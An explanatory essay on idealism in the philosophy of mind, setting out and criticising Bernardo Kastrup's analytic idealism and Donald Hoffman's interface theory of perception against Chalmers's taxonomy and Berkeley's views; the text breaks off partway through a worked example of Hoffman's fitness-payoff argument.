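# Idealism as a theory of mind: Bernardo Kastrup's and Donald Hoffman's versions and the objections to them

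## What idealism claims about mind and matter

Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental. On this view, brains, rocks and stars exist, but they depend on mind or are how mental activity appears to an observer. Philosophers in India and Europe have defended versions of idealism for centuries. Bernardo Kastrup, a Dutch philosopher and computer engineer, and Donald Hoffman, an American cognitive scientist, have brought it to a wide audience again. Each offers his version as an answer to the old problem of how consciousness relates to the brain.

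### Experience and the hard problem

When someone bites into a lemon, acid reaches receptors on the tongue, the receptors send signals along nerves to the brain, the face puckers and the mouth waters. A physiologist can describe each step. The person also tastes something sour, and how it tastes to them is an example of what philosophers call experience, or phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers usually say that a creature has experience if there is something it is like to be that creature.

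The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any physical process. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in the 1990s to distinguish it from "easy" problems, such as how the brain tells sour from sweet. The easy problems may take a century to solve, but researchers know that a solution would describe the mechanism responsible. It seems that one could describe the whole mechanism for detecting sourness and still ask why an experience of taste accompanies it.

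### The rival answers

In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* (2019), Chalmers recalls a saying from his student days that people begin as materialists (an older word for physicalists), then become dualists, then panpsychists, and finally idealists. He has found nobody else who remembers it. The sequence is a good guide to the options because people make each move in response to a difficulty in the previous view.

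Physicalism is the view that reality is fundamentally physical and that experience depends wholly on physical facts. For a physicalist, a complete account of the tongue, nerves and brain includes everything about the sour taste of a lemon, just as a complete account of moving molecules includes everything about the heat of a gas. The view is simple and is supported by the record of the sciences. Its main difficulty is the hard problem. We can work out from the motion of molecules why a gas expands and why it burns the hand, but nobody can yet work out from the neurons why the lemon tastes of anything. Many physicalists reply that this gap is due to the limits of present knowledge or human concepts, so we can't conclude anything from it about what the world contains.

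Dualists accept the gap as real and conclude that mind and matter are two fundamentally different kinds of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* entry, this leaves them with a disunified picture of nature and a deep difficulty about how mind and brain interact. Physics appears to be causally closed, meaning that physical events have sufficient physical causes. If the sour taste is non-physical, then either it helps move the muscles that pucker the face and physics is not closed, or the nerves are enough to move them and the taste has no effect. The second option is hard to believe about tastes and even harder to believe about pain.

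Panpsychism is the view that the basic constituents of matter have simple experiences. One argument for it starts from a limit of physics. Physicists define mass by what massive things do, which is resist acceleration and attract other masses. This definition leaves open what those things are in themselves, and panpsychists put experience there. Experience can then have a causal role without breaking physical law, because it is the thing whose behaviour physicists describe. A panpsychist needn't believe that a rock has a mind, only that its smallest parts have experience. The main difficulty is the combination problem, which is how many simple subjects could form one richer subject. The psychologist William James raised this serious objection in 1890. *The combination problem for panpsychism*, listed on PhilPapers, says that it threatens whatever advantage panpsychists had gained over their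 rivals.

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the one fundamental conscious thing. Quantum mechanics gives this view some support, because certain quantum properties belong to whole systems, and perhaps ultimately to the whole universe, rather than to single particles. The main difficulty for cosmopsychists is the decombination problem, which is to explain how one all-inclusive subject could contain many subjects who cannot experience what the others experience.

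A panpsychist or cosmopsychist becomes an idealist by adding that nothing non-mental is fundamental. Someone who thinks that electrons have experience, but that space and time are fundamental and not mental, is a panpsychist but not an idealist. Chalmers calls the stricter position "pure" and sees advantages in it. It has only one kind of fundamental property, people know examples of that kind at first hand, and the old puzzle about how mind and matter interact becomes a question about how mental things affect one another. But a pure idealist must explain how space, time and causation all arise from experience. Idealism also reverses the hard problem. An idealist doesn't need to explain how matter produces the taste of a lemon, but must explain why a world of experience looks like lemons, tongues and neurons, and looks much the same to everybody.

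### Berkeley and the unperceived tree

George Berkeley (1685–1753), the Irish bishop whose version of idealism is still the best known, believed that ordinary objects such as lemons exist, and his idealism was a theory of what they are. Idealism can easily be mistaken for doubt about the external world, but Berkeley blamed such doubt on his opponents, who held that material things are the hidden causes of sensations. If they were right, he argued, the senses would mislead people about what material things are like, and the same sensations could occur even if no material things existed.

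The theory has two parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley (1685—1753)* keeps apart: idealism, the thesis that everything is a mind or depends on one, and immaterialism, the thesis that matter does not exist. By matter Berkeley meant things that would exist even if there were no minds. He had no quarrel with houses and mountains. His core argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* entry reconstructs it, is very short:

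1. People perceive ordinary objects, such as houses and mountains.
2. People perceive only ideas (his word for the contents of a mind, sensations among them).
3. So ordinary objects are ideas.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is more open to dispute. A follower of John Locke would say that people perceive ideas directly and mountains indirectly, through ideas that resemble them. Berkeley answered that an idea can resemble only another idea, since nobody can compare a sensation with an unsensed object. A philosopher today is more likely to reject the premise outright and say that people perceive the mountain itself. Berkeley argued against that view by pointing out that qualities vary with the perceiver. The same thing can be hot to one hand and cold to the other, he said, and a mind-independent thing could not be both. The obvious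 reply is that at least one hand is mistaken. Berkeley then asked how anyone could tell which, and this question is a stronger challenge than the argument he was defending.

Berkeley's motto was that to be is to be perceived, which raises the question of whether a tree exists when no one is looking at it. He answered that God perceives it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who didn't rely on God, treated physical things as permanent possibilities of sensation, so the tree exists in the sense that anyone who went to look would see it. Chalmers thinks Mill's view fails because it doesn't explain the order in our sensations. A table's appearance changes in an orderly way as we walk around it, and the order is still there when we come back the next day. Most people would say the table causes this order. Mill can't, because for him the table consists of those possible sensations,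 so he has no explanation for how they are coordinated.

Chalmers therefore separates Berkeley's kind of idealism, which he calls anti-realist, from a realist kind. A realist idealist holds that the physical world is mental but exists whether or not any creature perceives it. On this view, physicists discover the world's structure, and experience is what has that structure. As Chalmers puts it, the physical world "just has a surprising nature". The common objection that the moon does not vanish when everyone looks away does not apply to this position. Chalmers remarks that philosophers have never examined realist idealism as closely as Berkeley's.

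### Micro, macro and cosmic idealism

Idealists also disagree about whose minds are fundamental, and Chalmers sorts them by the size of the mind.

Micro-idealism is the view that everything is made up of the mental states of the smallest entities, such as quarks and photons. Leibniz held something close to this view in the early eighteenth century, but Chalmers knows of no present-day philosopher who is committed to it. Micro-idealists face the combination problem and also have trouble explaining space. If only experience is fundamental, then some experiential relation between two separate subjects must account for the distance between two particles a metre apart, and it is very hard to think of such a relation.

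Macro-idealists start from the minds of humans and perhaps other animals. Mill is one, and so is Berkeley if one leaves God out of his theory. The difficulty is that much of what happens in the universe, such as the movement of a particle far from any life, is never experienced by any creature, so there are too few experiences to make up a world.

Cosmic idealists take a single mind as fundamental, that of the universe or of a god. Several nineteenth-century German and British idealists leaned this way, as do the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta and some Buddhists. Cosmic idealists have less trouble explaining distance, because experiences within one mind already stand in similar relations. For example, a patch of red can lie to the left of a patch of green in a single visual field. They still face the decombination problem. Chalmers considers cosmic idealism the most promising version of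 idealism and about as promising as any form of panpsychism, but he concludes that every position on the mind–body problem is implausible, even though one of them must be true.

Chalmers classifies Kastrup as a cosmic idealist but finds Hoffman harder to place. On his reading, Hoffman holds that the objects people perceive exist only as experiences, which resembles Berkeley's view, but that the world beyond them consists of "conscious agents" that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Chalmers could not tell whether all these agents are creatures of roughly human size. If they are, Hoffman is a macro-idealist, and his theory has far too few experiences to account for the order of nature. If there are also agents for every particle, or one for the whole cosmos, his view is mixed and avoids that objection.

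*Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism* objects that sorting idealism by size suits panpsychists and reduces idealism to a poor substitute for their view, even though the older objective idealists gave the subject of experience a special role that has nothing to do with size. That may well be fair as history, but the scheme works for Kastrup and Hoffman because they disagree about how many fundamental minds there are.

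### Bernardo Kastrup and Donald Hoffman

Kastrup argues that there is one universal consciousness and that living beings are dissociated parts of it, somewhat as one patient can have several personalities. He calls this view analytic idealism. Born in Brazil in 1974, he took a doctorate in computer engineering at Eindhoven in 2001 and worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, at Philips' research laboratories and at the chip-equipment maker ASML. He took a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Radboud University Nijmegen in 2019, with a dissertation on analytic idealism. He has also argued for the view in *Why Materialism Is Baloney* (2014), the more academic *The Idea of the World* (2019) and the short *Analytic Idealism in a Nutshell* (2025). He directs the Essentia Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that publishes work on idealism, and runs Euclyd, a company that makes AI systems.

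Hoffman's field is vision. According to *What’s outside the simulation with Donald Hoffman?* (2026), from the University of California, Irvine, he took his doctorate in computational psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983, worked briefly as a research scientist in its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and moved to Irvine the same year. There he studied how people see shape, motion and colour, and he is now professor emeritus. A physicalist could accept almost all of *Visual Intelligence* (1998), his book about perception. He openly argued for idealism in a 2008 paper, "Conscious Realism and the Mind-Body Problem", and reached a large readership with *The Case Against Reality* (2019), which compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide the circuitry. In 2026 he co-founded the Trace Institute to develop the mathematics of conscious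 agents. Nautilus' *Turning the psychedelic experience into a math problem* summarises his position as the view that consciousness is the most fundamental property of the universe and physical reality is an interface.

Kastrup and Hoffman both hold that matter is how mental activity appears to an observer. Kastrup has to explain how many minds arise from the single mind he starts with, whereas Hoffman begins with many conscious agents and must account for how they combine into larger ones.

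### Support among researchers

*Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, lists idealism as one of four broad positions on the hard problem, alongside physicalism, dualism and dual-aspect monism (the view that mind and matter are two sides of one thing). Few researchers choose it. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked people at two consciousness conferences in 2025 which theories on a list they found most promising, and let them choose as many as they liked. Of 247 respondents, 17 (7%) chose idealist theories. About as many chose dualist theories, 15% chose panpsychist ones, and 39% chose the most popular option, the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

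Among the respondents, 11% of philosophers chose idealism, compared with 3% of neuroscientists. Those percentages represent only eight people and two, so the contrast is only suggestive. The respondents had also chosen to take part, and the questionnaire didn't define the theories, so some may have had Berkeley in mind and others something closer to Kastrup. Chalmers cites an older poll of philosophers, which he helped to run, that found 4.3% support for idealism. The alternatives in that poll were scepticism and "non-skeptical realism", and Chalmers admits that this wording left no room for idealists who are also realists.

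The picture is less clear among neuroscientists at large. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,657 of them. About 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, yet 37% agreed with a statement of dualism, so some must have agreed with both. Only 38% thought that neuroscience can explain the existence of subjective experience or ever will. Fewer than 2% of the researchers who received the invitation responded, and those interested in the question were probably more likely to respond. Idealism was not among the five positions the survey presented.

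## Kastrup's analytic idealism: one consciousness, many minds

Kastrup uses the psychiatric term "alter" for each dissociated part of universal consciousness, whether a person, a cat or an amoeba. The rest of universal consciousness appears to an alter as the lifeless world, and other alters appear to it as the bodies of other organisms.

Kastrup set out the theory in an article, *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018). He reprinted it without substantive changes as the core of his doctoral thesis, *Analytic Idealism* (2019), and added some clarifications for readers who had misunderstood it. He had already reached the same theory in *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017) by asking what would explain four facts: brain activity correlates closely with the experiences people report, everyone seems to inhabit the same universe, nature follows laws that nobody can change by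 wishing, and large physical things break down into tiny ones. He admits that at first sight all four fit physicalism better than idealism.

### The case against physicalism

Physicists describe a particle by properties such as mass, charge and spin. Kastrup points out that we can't work out from these properties how warmth or redness feels. If someone proposed that spin in one direction produces a feeling of cold and spin in the other a feeling of warmth, someone else could propose the reverse, and nothing about spin would settle who was right. No physicalist ties feelings to single particles like this, but Kastrup thinks the same problem arises however many particles there are and however they are arranged.

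He relies here on an argument by the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg:

1. Physicists describe things only by how they differ from other things. A positive charge, for example, is one that behaves differently from a negative charge. These are "bare" differences, because the description leaves out what the things are in themselves.
2. Experiences also differ from one another, and people can grade the differences. Yellow looks more different from red than from orange. With a number for each such difference, one could draw up a table of the structure of colour experience.
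3. One can get the table from the colours, but one can't get the colours from the table. Someone who had only the numbers could not work out what yellow looks like.
4. So a pattern of bare differences never entails a quality of experience. The facts of physics are all patterns of this kind, so they don't entail one either.

Rosenberg illustrates this with a field of tightly packed yellow and red dots, which looks orange from far away. Yellow and green dots with the same size and arrangement, and the same difference in wavelength, would look some other colour. The same pattern of differences would then go with two different experiences, so it could not by itself explain why the first field looks orange.

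The illustration is weaker than the argument. The two fields of dots differ physically in more than wavelength. Red and green light act differently on the three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, so the fields produce different brain activity, and a physicalist would expect them to look different. Rosenberg would need two cases that match in every physical respect, including the brain, but still differ in colour, and nobody can produce such a pair. Step 3 remains, and it precisely states the hard problem. A physicalist can agree that nobody could deduce yellow from the numbers and still hold that seeing yellow is a physical state. Kastrup concedes that he can't refute someone who expects the hard problem to be solved one day. He asks such readers to hear the rest of his theory and then compare it with their own view.

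### Particles as pixels

Panpsychists agree with Kastrup that experience is fundamental, but they attribute it to the smallest particles because bodies consist of particles. Kastrup thinks this inference is a mistake. People know about particles only through perception, even when what they perceive is the reading on an instrument. He compares particles to pixels, because they are the smallest pieces of the perceived world that physicists can distinguish. A person filmed in a studio does not consist of pixels just because the image on the screen does. A body is also something people perceive, so its division into particles may be a feature of perception and not of the mind whose body it is.

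This removes one reason for thinking that human minds consist of tiny minds. It doesn't show that they don't.

### From experience to one consciousness

Kastrup's 2017 derivation starts from the claim that wherever there is an experience, something has it. He considers it simplest to assume that the experience and whatever has it are the same kind of thing. Since he thinks the hard problem is insoluble, he concludes that no physical arrangement produces this thing, so it must be fundamental. Brains come with experience and consist of the same material as everything else, so he argues that denying experience to the rest of the universe would put an arbitrary break in nature. He adds that the same laws hold everywhere, accepts the argument from quantum mechanics for treating the universe as a single whole, and concludes that there is one universal consciousness.

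This argument does not imply that thermostats have minds of their own. A neuron's activity contributes to a person's experience, but as far as anyone can tell, the neuron has no experience of its own. Kastrup thinks of a thermostat in the same way, as a small part of a universe that has experience as a whole.

Two of the steps are doubtful. A physicalist will say that the break in nature isn't arbitrary, because brains process information in ways that rocks do not. Kastrup can dismiss this only because he has already ruled out that organisation produces experience, so his reply depends on the hard problem. The step to a single consciousness also fits badly with his argument about pixels. He objects when panpsychists infer that the perceiver is divided because the perceived world is, yet he infers that universal consciousness is unified because the perceived world is. He could argue instead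 that one mind is simpler than many, but then the physics would add nothing to his case.

In the 2018 article he takes a different route, starting from Itay Shani's cosmopsychism. Shani holds that smaller subjects form in the conscious cosmos like vortices in an ocean. The smallest are particles, which combine to form people. Kastrup sees no reason to posit particle-sized subjects and then combine them into people. He draws the divisions directly at living organisms, arguing that metabolism sets them apart from everything else.

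Because Kastrup says there is only one universal mind, he has to explain five things: how that mind can have many fleeting experiences, why people can't read one another's thoughts, why the world doesn't look like thought, why brain activity goes together with experience, and why everyone experiences the same world.

### Experience as excitation

In Kastrup's view, universal consciousness lasts while individual experiences come and go. Each experience is a pattern of excitation in that consciousness. He compares it to a dance, which is just the dancer moving in a particular way. The taste of a lemon and a feeling of dread are likewise two ways in which one consciousness can be active. Nothing outside this consciousness has to excite it, because it has an inherent tendency to excite itself.

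Kastrup takes this model from physics. In quantum field theory, an electron is an excitation of a field that extends through all of space. He proposes to keep the mathematics and replace the field with universal consciousness. He expects the change to be straightforward and to lose no predictive power. He is right, since he doesn't alter any equation, but for the same reason he can't use the equations to work out which excitation is the taste of a lemon. They describe how excitations differ and change, and by Rosenberg's argument such a description is never enough to determine a quality. But Kastrup's proposal does spare him from explaining why there are any qualities at all.

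The comparison with a dance causes another difficulty, because dancers move in space and time. If universal consciousness did too, it would not be the only fundamental thing, because space and time would be equally fundamental. In his thesis Kastrup therefore treats vibration as a metaphor and says that space and time are qualities of experience. People can't describe anything without them, so he thinks any account of what lies beneath them is at best a projection, accurate as far as it goes.

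The philosopher Susan Schneider objected that experience flows from one moment to the next, so timeless experience is a contradiction. Kastrup answers that when people examine their own minds, they find only the present. In his view, the past consists of memories they have now, and the future consists of expectations they have now. He may be right about the past and the future, but the present itself seems to change, which was Schneider's point.

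### Private minds through dissociation

If there is only one consciousness, it is puzzling that one person can't turn their attention to another's thoughts. Kastrup starts his explanation with the way mental contents evoke one another. For example, a feeling can evoke an idea, the idea a memory, and the memory a thought. He represents this as a directed graph, in which each point is a mental content and an arrow from one point to another means that the first content can evoke the second. In an ordinary mind the graph is connected, so following the arrows can lead from any content to any other.

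Suppose a mind has only six contents. A tune calls up a memory of a beach, which calls up a feeling of calm, which calls up the tune again. The thought of a debt calls up worry, which calls up a plan to sell the car, which calls up the debt again. Two more links connect these groups. The calm also reminds the person of the debt, and the plan to sell the car reminds them of the beach, because they drove there. Each of the six contents can now lead, directly or through others, to the other five.

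Without the two arrows that join the groups, all six contents still exist and nothing changes within either group, but no chain of associations leads from the tune to the debt or back. This is dissociation in Kastrup's sense, and a group cut off in this way is an alter. If only the arrow from the calm to the debt disappears, access becomes one-sided, so the worried group still leads to the beach but the calm group no longer leads to the debt. The physician Morton Prince described a patient with this kind of one-sided access, a case Kastrup discusses in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious* (2017).

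An alter loses access to the rest of universal consciousness but remains part of it. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (2017), Kastrup compares an alter to database entries missing from the index. A search won't find them, although they are still in the database.

The idea comes from dissociative identity disorder, in which one patient has several personalities. Kastrup takes the psychiatric evidence for the disorder to show that one mind can divide. The blogger Peter Hankins asked why each personality doesn't then get a new body. Kastrup replied on his blog, under *Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"*, that the disorder is only an analogy for what happens in universal consciousness. He said that distinct, measurable processes in the patient's brain correspond to the separate bodies.

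Another objection is that dissociation in humans often cuts off memories of traumatic events, whereas universal consciousness had no outside world in which events could happen to it. In his thesis, Kastrup answers with a thought experiment about an infant who spends its whole life in perfect sensory deprivation. The infant would still have thoughts and feelings that triggered one another, and those links could break. So dissociation doesn't require memories of an outside world.

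The graph clearly models lost access, but it may not explain how a new subject comes into being. Two groups of contents with no arrows between them might belong to two minds, or to one mind that never connects them, and the graph would be the same in either case.

### Perception at the boundary

According to Kastrup, universal consciousness perceived nothing before there was life. It had only thoughts, his word for every experience other than perception, including feelings. The first living thing was the first alter. When it formed, a boundary separated the experiences inside it from those outside, and perception became possible.

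An alter can't call up what lies beyond its boundary, but what lies beyond can still affect it. Kastrup gives the example of someone who puts their feelings about trouble at home out of mind to work. They no longer feel the emotion, but it still makes their imagination gloomy and leads them to misunderstand colleagues. He calls this influence impingement. When the thoughts of universal consciousness impinge on an alter, excitations from the two sides interfere with each other at the boundary, and perception is the alter's experience of this interference. The skin, eyes and ears are what the boundary looks like from outside. An alter's thoughts also impinge on its surroundings, which is what happens when an organism acts on the world.

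To explain how thoughts outside a mind could cause something as different as colours and sounds inside it, Kastrup argues that the suppressed emotion also has effects unlike itself, since a misunderstanding doesn't feel like an emotion. He says colours and sounds are a coded representation of the thoughts outside, and supports this partly with Hoffman's comparison of perception to desktop icons and with work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and two colleagues.

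Friston's argument concerns what statisticians call a Markov blanket. For an organism, this is the set of states, such as those of the skin and sense organs, through which all influence between its inside and its surroundings must pass. The organism's internal states have to reflect its surroundings well enough for it to act, but they also have to stay within a limited range, or it will fall apart. In Kastrup's paraphrase, an organism that mirrored the world perfectly would have no upper limit on its internal disorder and would dissolve. To survive, an organism has to represent what matters in a compressed form. Kastrup identifies the blanket with the dissociative boundary.

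The argument gives good reason to expect that perception leaves things out, but a compressed version of something can still be the same kind of thing, as a summary of a story is still a story. So Kastrup still needs his example of the suppressed emotion to explain how thoughts could appear as colours. But that example comes from a human mind, which already has both emotions and perceptions, and he is trying to explain how perceptions arose in the first place.

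### The brain from outside

Each alter is a stream of experience from its own point of view. Its extrinsic appearance, Kastrup's term for how it looks to another alter, is a living body, including the brain. Suppose Ana is sad while Ben watches her brain activity on a scanner. Her sadness affects the mental activity that surrounds them both, which in turn affects Ben, and he perceives her face and the image on the screen. Her brain activity correlates with her sadness because it is what her sadness looks like to Ben. Kastrup therefore says that experience causes the body, in the sense that a body is only a set of perceptions, and denies that the body causes experience.

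But a blow to the head or a few glasses of wine can change what someone experiences, which suggests that the brain affects the mind. Kastrup answers that the blow and the wine are also extrinsic appearances of mental activity outside the person, which crosses the boundary and disrupts the experience inside. He sees nothing strange in this, since thoughts disrupt emotions every day. The answer is consistent, but it means that he expects the same correlations as a physicalist in ordinary cases, so those correlations can't count in favour of either view. He believes some unusual cases, such as the effects of psychedelics, do favour his.

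If a living body is the extrinsic appearance of experience, then every part of it must be, including the liver and the big toe. Yet people aren't aware of any experience that corresponds to the working of their liver. In his thesis, Kastrup singles this out as an objection that raises "some legitimate difficulties".

### Having an experience and reporting it

Kastrup's solution is to distinguish having an experience from knowing that one has it. Someone reading this sentence can notice the air moving through their nostrils. Kastrup thinks they were already feeling it before they paid attention, but didn't know that they were. Knowing is a second experience, which the psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls a re-representation of the first, and this second experience can misrepresent the first. In ordinary dreams, people have vivid experiences but rarely reflect that they are having them.

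To report an experience, even to themselves, a person must also know that they are having it. Someone who says they felt nothing may therefore still have had an experience. They may have felt something without knowing it, or the feeling may belong to a part of their mind that has become dissociated from the part that reports. Kastrup thinks that universal consciousness divides into people through dissociation, and that a person's mind can divide again in the same way. On this basis he suggests that every mental process may be conscious, and that the liver and the toe correspond to experiences that nobody can report.

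He applies the distinction to two well-known findings. In experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, brain activity that prepares a simple movement began a fraction of a second before people reported deciding to move. Many took this to show that the brain decides first and consciousness follows. Kastrup replies that the decision may have been conscious from the start and become reportable a moment later. The other finding is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing yet can tell moving objects apart. Kastrup thinks they see the objects but don't know it. He notes that the brain activity neuroscientists associate with reported experience often involves signals that go back and forth between regions. These signals might be the appearance of an experience triggering knowledge of itself, which then directs attention back to the experience.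 If so, researchers have mistaken the brain activity that goes with self-reflection for the activity that goes with experience in general.

The distinction is sound, and dreams illustrate it well. Breathing is a less certain example, because a critic can say that attention created the sensation. Kastrup accepts that reports can't distinguish a process without experience from an experience that nobody reflects on. That protects him from Libet's results and the objection about the liver, but leaves him without evidence that the liver corresponds to any experience.

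### A shared and lawful world

Kastrup compares alters to islands in a single ocean. In his view, two people in a room see the same furniture because the same thoughts of universal consciousness affect them both. They can't rearrange it by wishing, because a wish occurs inside an alter and can't directly change what lies outside. Kastrup adds that much of a person's own mental activity, such as a nightmare, is also beyond the control of the will.

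In his thesis, Kastrup considers a simpler idealism in which universal consciousness dreams the world and broadcasts the dream to everyone as they experience it. He rejects it because people who merely received a broadcast wouldn't see each other, just as two televisions tuned to the same channel show the same film but don't show each other. The people they saw would be images with no minds behind them. He thinks Berkeley's theory is similar, because Berkeley's God keeps in existence the very things that people perceive. For Kastrup, what exists when nobody is looking is unlike anything people perceive. It existed for billions of years before life began and would continue if all life died out.

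One objection to Kastrup's account of natural law is that thoughts are disorderly, whereas nature is not. He replies that human thoughts are unstable because humans evolved under pressure on a particular planet, and universal consciousness has no such history. He compares the laws of nature to archetypes, a term some psychologists use for inborn patterns that shape a person's thinking. The laws limit what universal consciousness can do, much as the physical form of a surface limits how it can vibrate. Kastrup accepts the same basic regularities as a physicalist but places them in consciousness. He doesn't explain why nature is orderly, but a physicalist doesn't explain the most basic laws either.

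Kastrup treats the human mind as the best available sample of how universal consciousness works when he explains private minds, but he warns against giving universal consciousness human characteristics when he explains the laws of nature. Either approach may be reasonable, but he offers no rule for deciding which characteristics carry over.

### Instinct without deliberation

Kastrup thinks universal consciousness does not make choices as people do, so it is a mistake to ask why it would choose to split into creatures that suffer. He links self-reflection to the formation of alters, so the activity outside them may unfold by something like instinct. He attributes only raw experience to the universe as a whole, and this need not include any capacity to acquire knowledge. He is tentative about the details, and in the preface to *The Idea of the World* he calls universal thought "possibly instinctual".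 In his reply to Hankins, he imagines that the thoughts that existed before perception were mathematical and came with a feeling for symmetry.

Kastrup also argues from natural history. Creatures that can reflect on their own minds appeared only after billions of years of cosmic and biological evolution, so universal consciousness probably lacked this ability at the start. Richard Grego, who supports analytic idealism, disputes the argument in *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind* (2025). He thinks an idealist shouldn't draw conclusions about universal consciousness from evolution, which belongs to the world of appearances. He would rather rely on meditation and mystical experience, in which people have often reported a self-aware and compassionate ground of existence.

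According to an editor's note to the essay, Kastrup's answer is that physical evolution is what certain mental processes look like to an alter. This is a fair reply, because an appearance can still be informative about what lies behind it. But an argument about what came first is awkward for someone who believes that time is only a quality of experience. The mystical reports are not strong evidence either, since they come from human beings, who may be bringing their own self-awareness and compassion to the experience.

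### Seeing an apple

Suppose Ana looks at an apple on a table. On Kastrup's account, mental activity beyond her boundary, which is not itself red, round or sweet, impinges on her. Some of this activity might belong to other alters, because an apple's cells stay alive for some time after picking, but the steps would be the same with a glass apple. A physicist would say that light from the apple reaches her retina. Kastrup would agree, but add that the light and the retina are what the impingement looks like.

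Ana experiences the result as a red, round shape. The red gives her useful information about what is outside without resembling it. Grego reports that Kastrup compares this to flying by instruments, where a pilot can learn about the weather from the dials without seeing the sky. The perception then calls up other contents of her mind, such as hunger or the memory of an orchard. At this stage she may not know that she is seeing anything. If she attends to the perception, she has the further experience of knowing that she sees an apple, and she can then say so.

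Ben sees the apple too, because the same activity impinges on him. If he could watch Ana's brain at that moment, he would see activity in its visual areas, which is how her experience of the apple would appear to him. Neither of them can turn the apple into a pear by wishing, but Ana can pick it up, because her intention impinges on what lies outside her. When they put it back and leave the room, nothing on the table is red or round anymore, but the mental activity continues and will look like an apple again when they return.

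## Hoffman's interface theory and the argument from evolution

Hoffman arrived at his comparison of perception to desktop icons, which Kastrup cites, by thinking about natural selection. Physicalists accept natural selection too, so if his argument works, it should trouble people who reject idealism.

Hoffman concludes that perception evolved to guide action, as desktop icons guide a computer user, and not to show reality's structure. He calls this the interface theory of perception. Most vision scientists believe instead that human perception is largely veridical, meaning that its structure at least partly matches the world's. They know that people can't see ultraviolet light and that illusions fool them, but they think people perceive ordinary middle-sized objects accurately. They usually argue from evolution that ancestors who saw more accurately had an advantage and so left more descendants.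 Hoffman (2009), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, quotes several colleagues who hold this view and includes his own earlier statement of it.

### Icons on a desktop

Hoffman compares human perception to a computer interface in which space and time are the desktop and physical objects are the icons. A file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, though the file is neither blue nor rectangular and its contents may be scattered across the computer's memory. The icon is useful because it lets the user open, copy or delete the file without knowing anything about voltages and circuits. Hoffman doesn't deny that something exists when nobody is looking, but he thinks it doesn't resemble a table or a stone, and he doubts that it is in space and time at all.

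He also applies the comparison to causes. When a user drags an icon to the bin, the icon's movement seems to delete the file, but it does nothing inside the computer. Hoffman and Prakash (2014) make the same claim about billiard balls in *Objects of consciousness*. When one ball strikes another, people can use the collision to predict what they will see next, but the first ball doesn't make the second one move.

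The comparison is imperfect because folder icons, for example, do reflect how a computer organises its files. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash concede this in *The interface theory of perception* and base their argument on the mathematics instead.

One might ask why Hoffman doesn't step in front of a speeding train if it is only an icon. He answers that people should take their icons seriously but not literally. A user who drags a blue icon to the bin by mistake can lose months of work, even though the file itself was never blue. Similarly, a person who steps in front of the train will die, but it doesn't follow that what kills them is, in itself, a long metal object moving through space. Hoffman usually makes this point with a snake instead of a train. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, a later handbook chapter, he describes the mistake as inferring "I must take my perceptions literally"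 from "I must take my perceptions seriously". He thinks Samuel Johnson made this mistake when he kicked a stone and claimed to have refuted Berkeley.

The answer refutes the objection, but it doesn't support the interface theory, because a train would be just as deadly if it were exactly as it looks.

### From colour to space

Many people already accept something like the interface theory for colours and tastes. John Locke distinguished primary qualities, such as bulk, shape and motion, from secondary qualities, such as colour and smell. He thought our ideas of primary qualities resemble something in the object, but our ideas of secondary qualities do not. On this view, a lemon really is roughly oval, but nothing in it resembles its yellow look or its sour taste. Most vision scientists who treat perception as statistical estimation hold a modern version of this view. They think the brain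 estimates the true shapes of things, while colour is a convenient label for how surfaces reflect light.

Hoffman treats shape, size, position and motion, along with space and time themselves, as mere appearances, like colour. To the claim that a stone is really a cloud of atoms and mostly empty space, he answers that atoms are icons too, much as Kastrup treats particles as pixels. Hoffman's contribution is the evolutionary argument for this view. Long before him, Leibniz suspected that the ideas of size, shape and motion also contain something imaginary, and Kant added space and everything in it to Locke's list of mere appearances.

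Extending the idea of labels from colour to shape and space is a big step. Scientists can say what yellow stands for because they can describe surfaces and wavelengths without mentioning how yellow looks. If shape and space are also labels, nobody yet has the vocabulary to say what they stand for.

### Payoffs and accuracy

Hoffman's favourite example is an Australian jewel beetle. The males find females by looking for something shiny, dimpled and brown, and they prefer it large. This worked well until people began throwing beer bottles out of their cars. The bottles were shiny, dimpled and the right shade of brown, but much larger than any female, so the males swarmed over them and ignored the females.

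Someone who believes that perception is veridical can accept this story. The vision scientist David Marr thought that flies and frogs get by on simple tricks of this kind, but that human vision represents the real surfaces of things. Hoffman needs a more general argument to reach a conclusion about humans, and he bases it on fitness payoffs. A fitness payoff is what an action contributes to an organism's survival and reproduction in a given state of the world.

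A fitness payoff depends on the state of the world and on the organism, its condition and its action. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which nourish a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and offer nothing to a koala that has eaten and is looking for a mate. Once the organism, its condition and the action are fixed, each state of the world has a definite payoff.

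More of something does not always bring a higher payoff. Too little or too much oxygen kills people, and Prakash and colleagues put the safe range at 19.5% to 23.5%. An animal that could tell only whether oxygen was above or below some level would miss one of these dangers. It would be better off with one sensation for "safe" and another for "dangerous", even though the second would cover both too little oxygen and too much.

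### A creature with two percepts

Simple arithmetic shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the amount of water at a site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The payoff is 1 when the amount is 50 and falls linearly to 0 at both ends. A creature has only two percepts, so it can sort sites into only two kinds. It must choose between two random sites.

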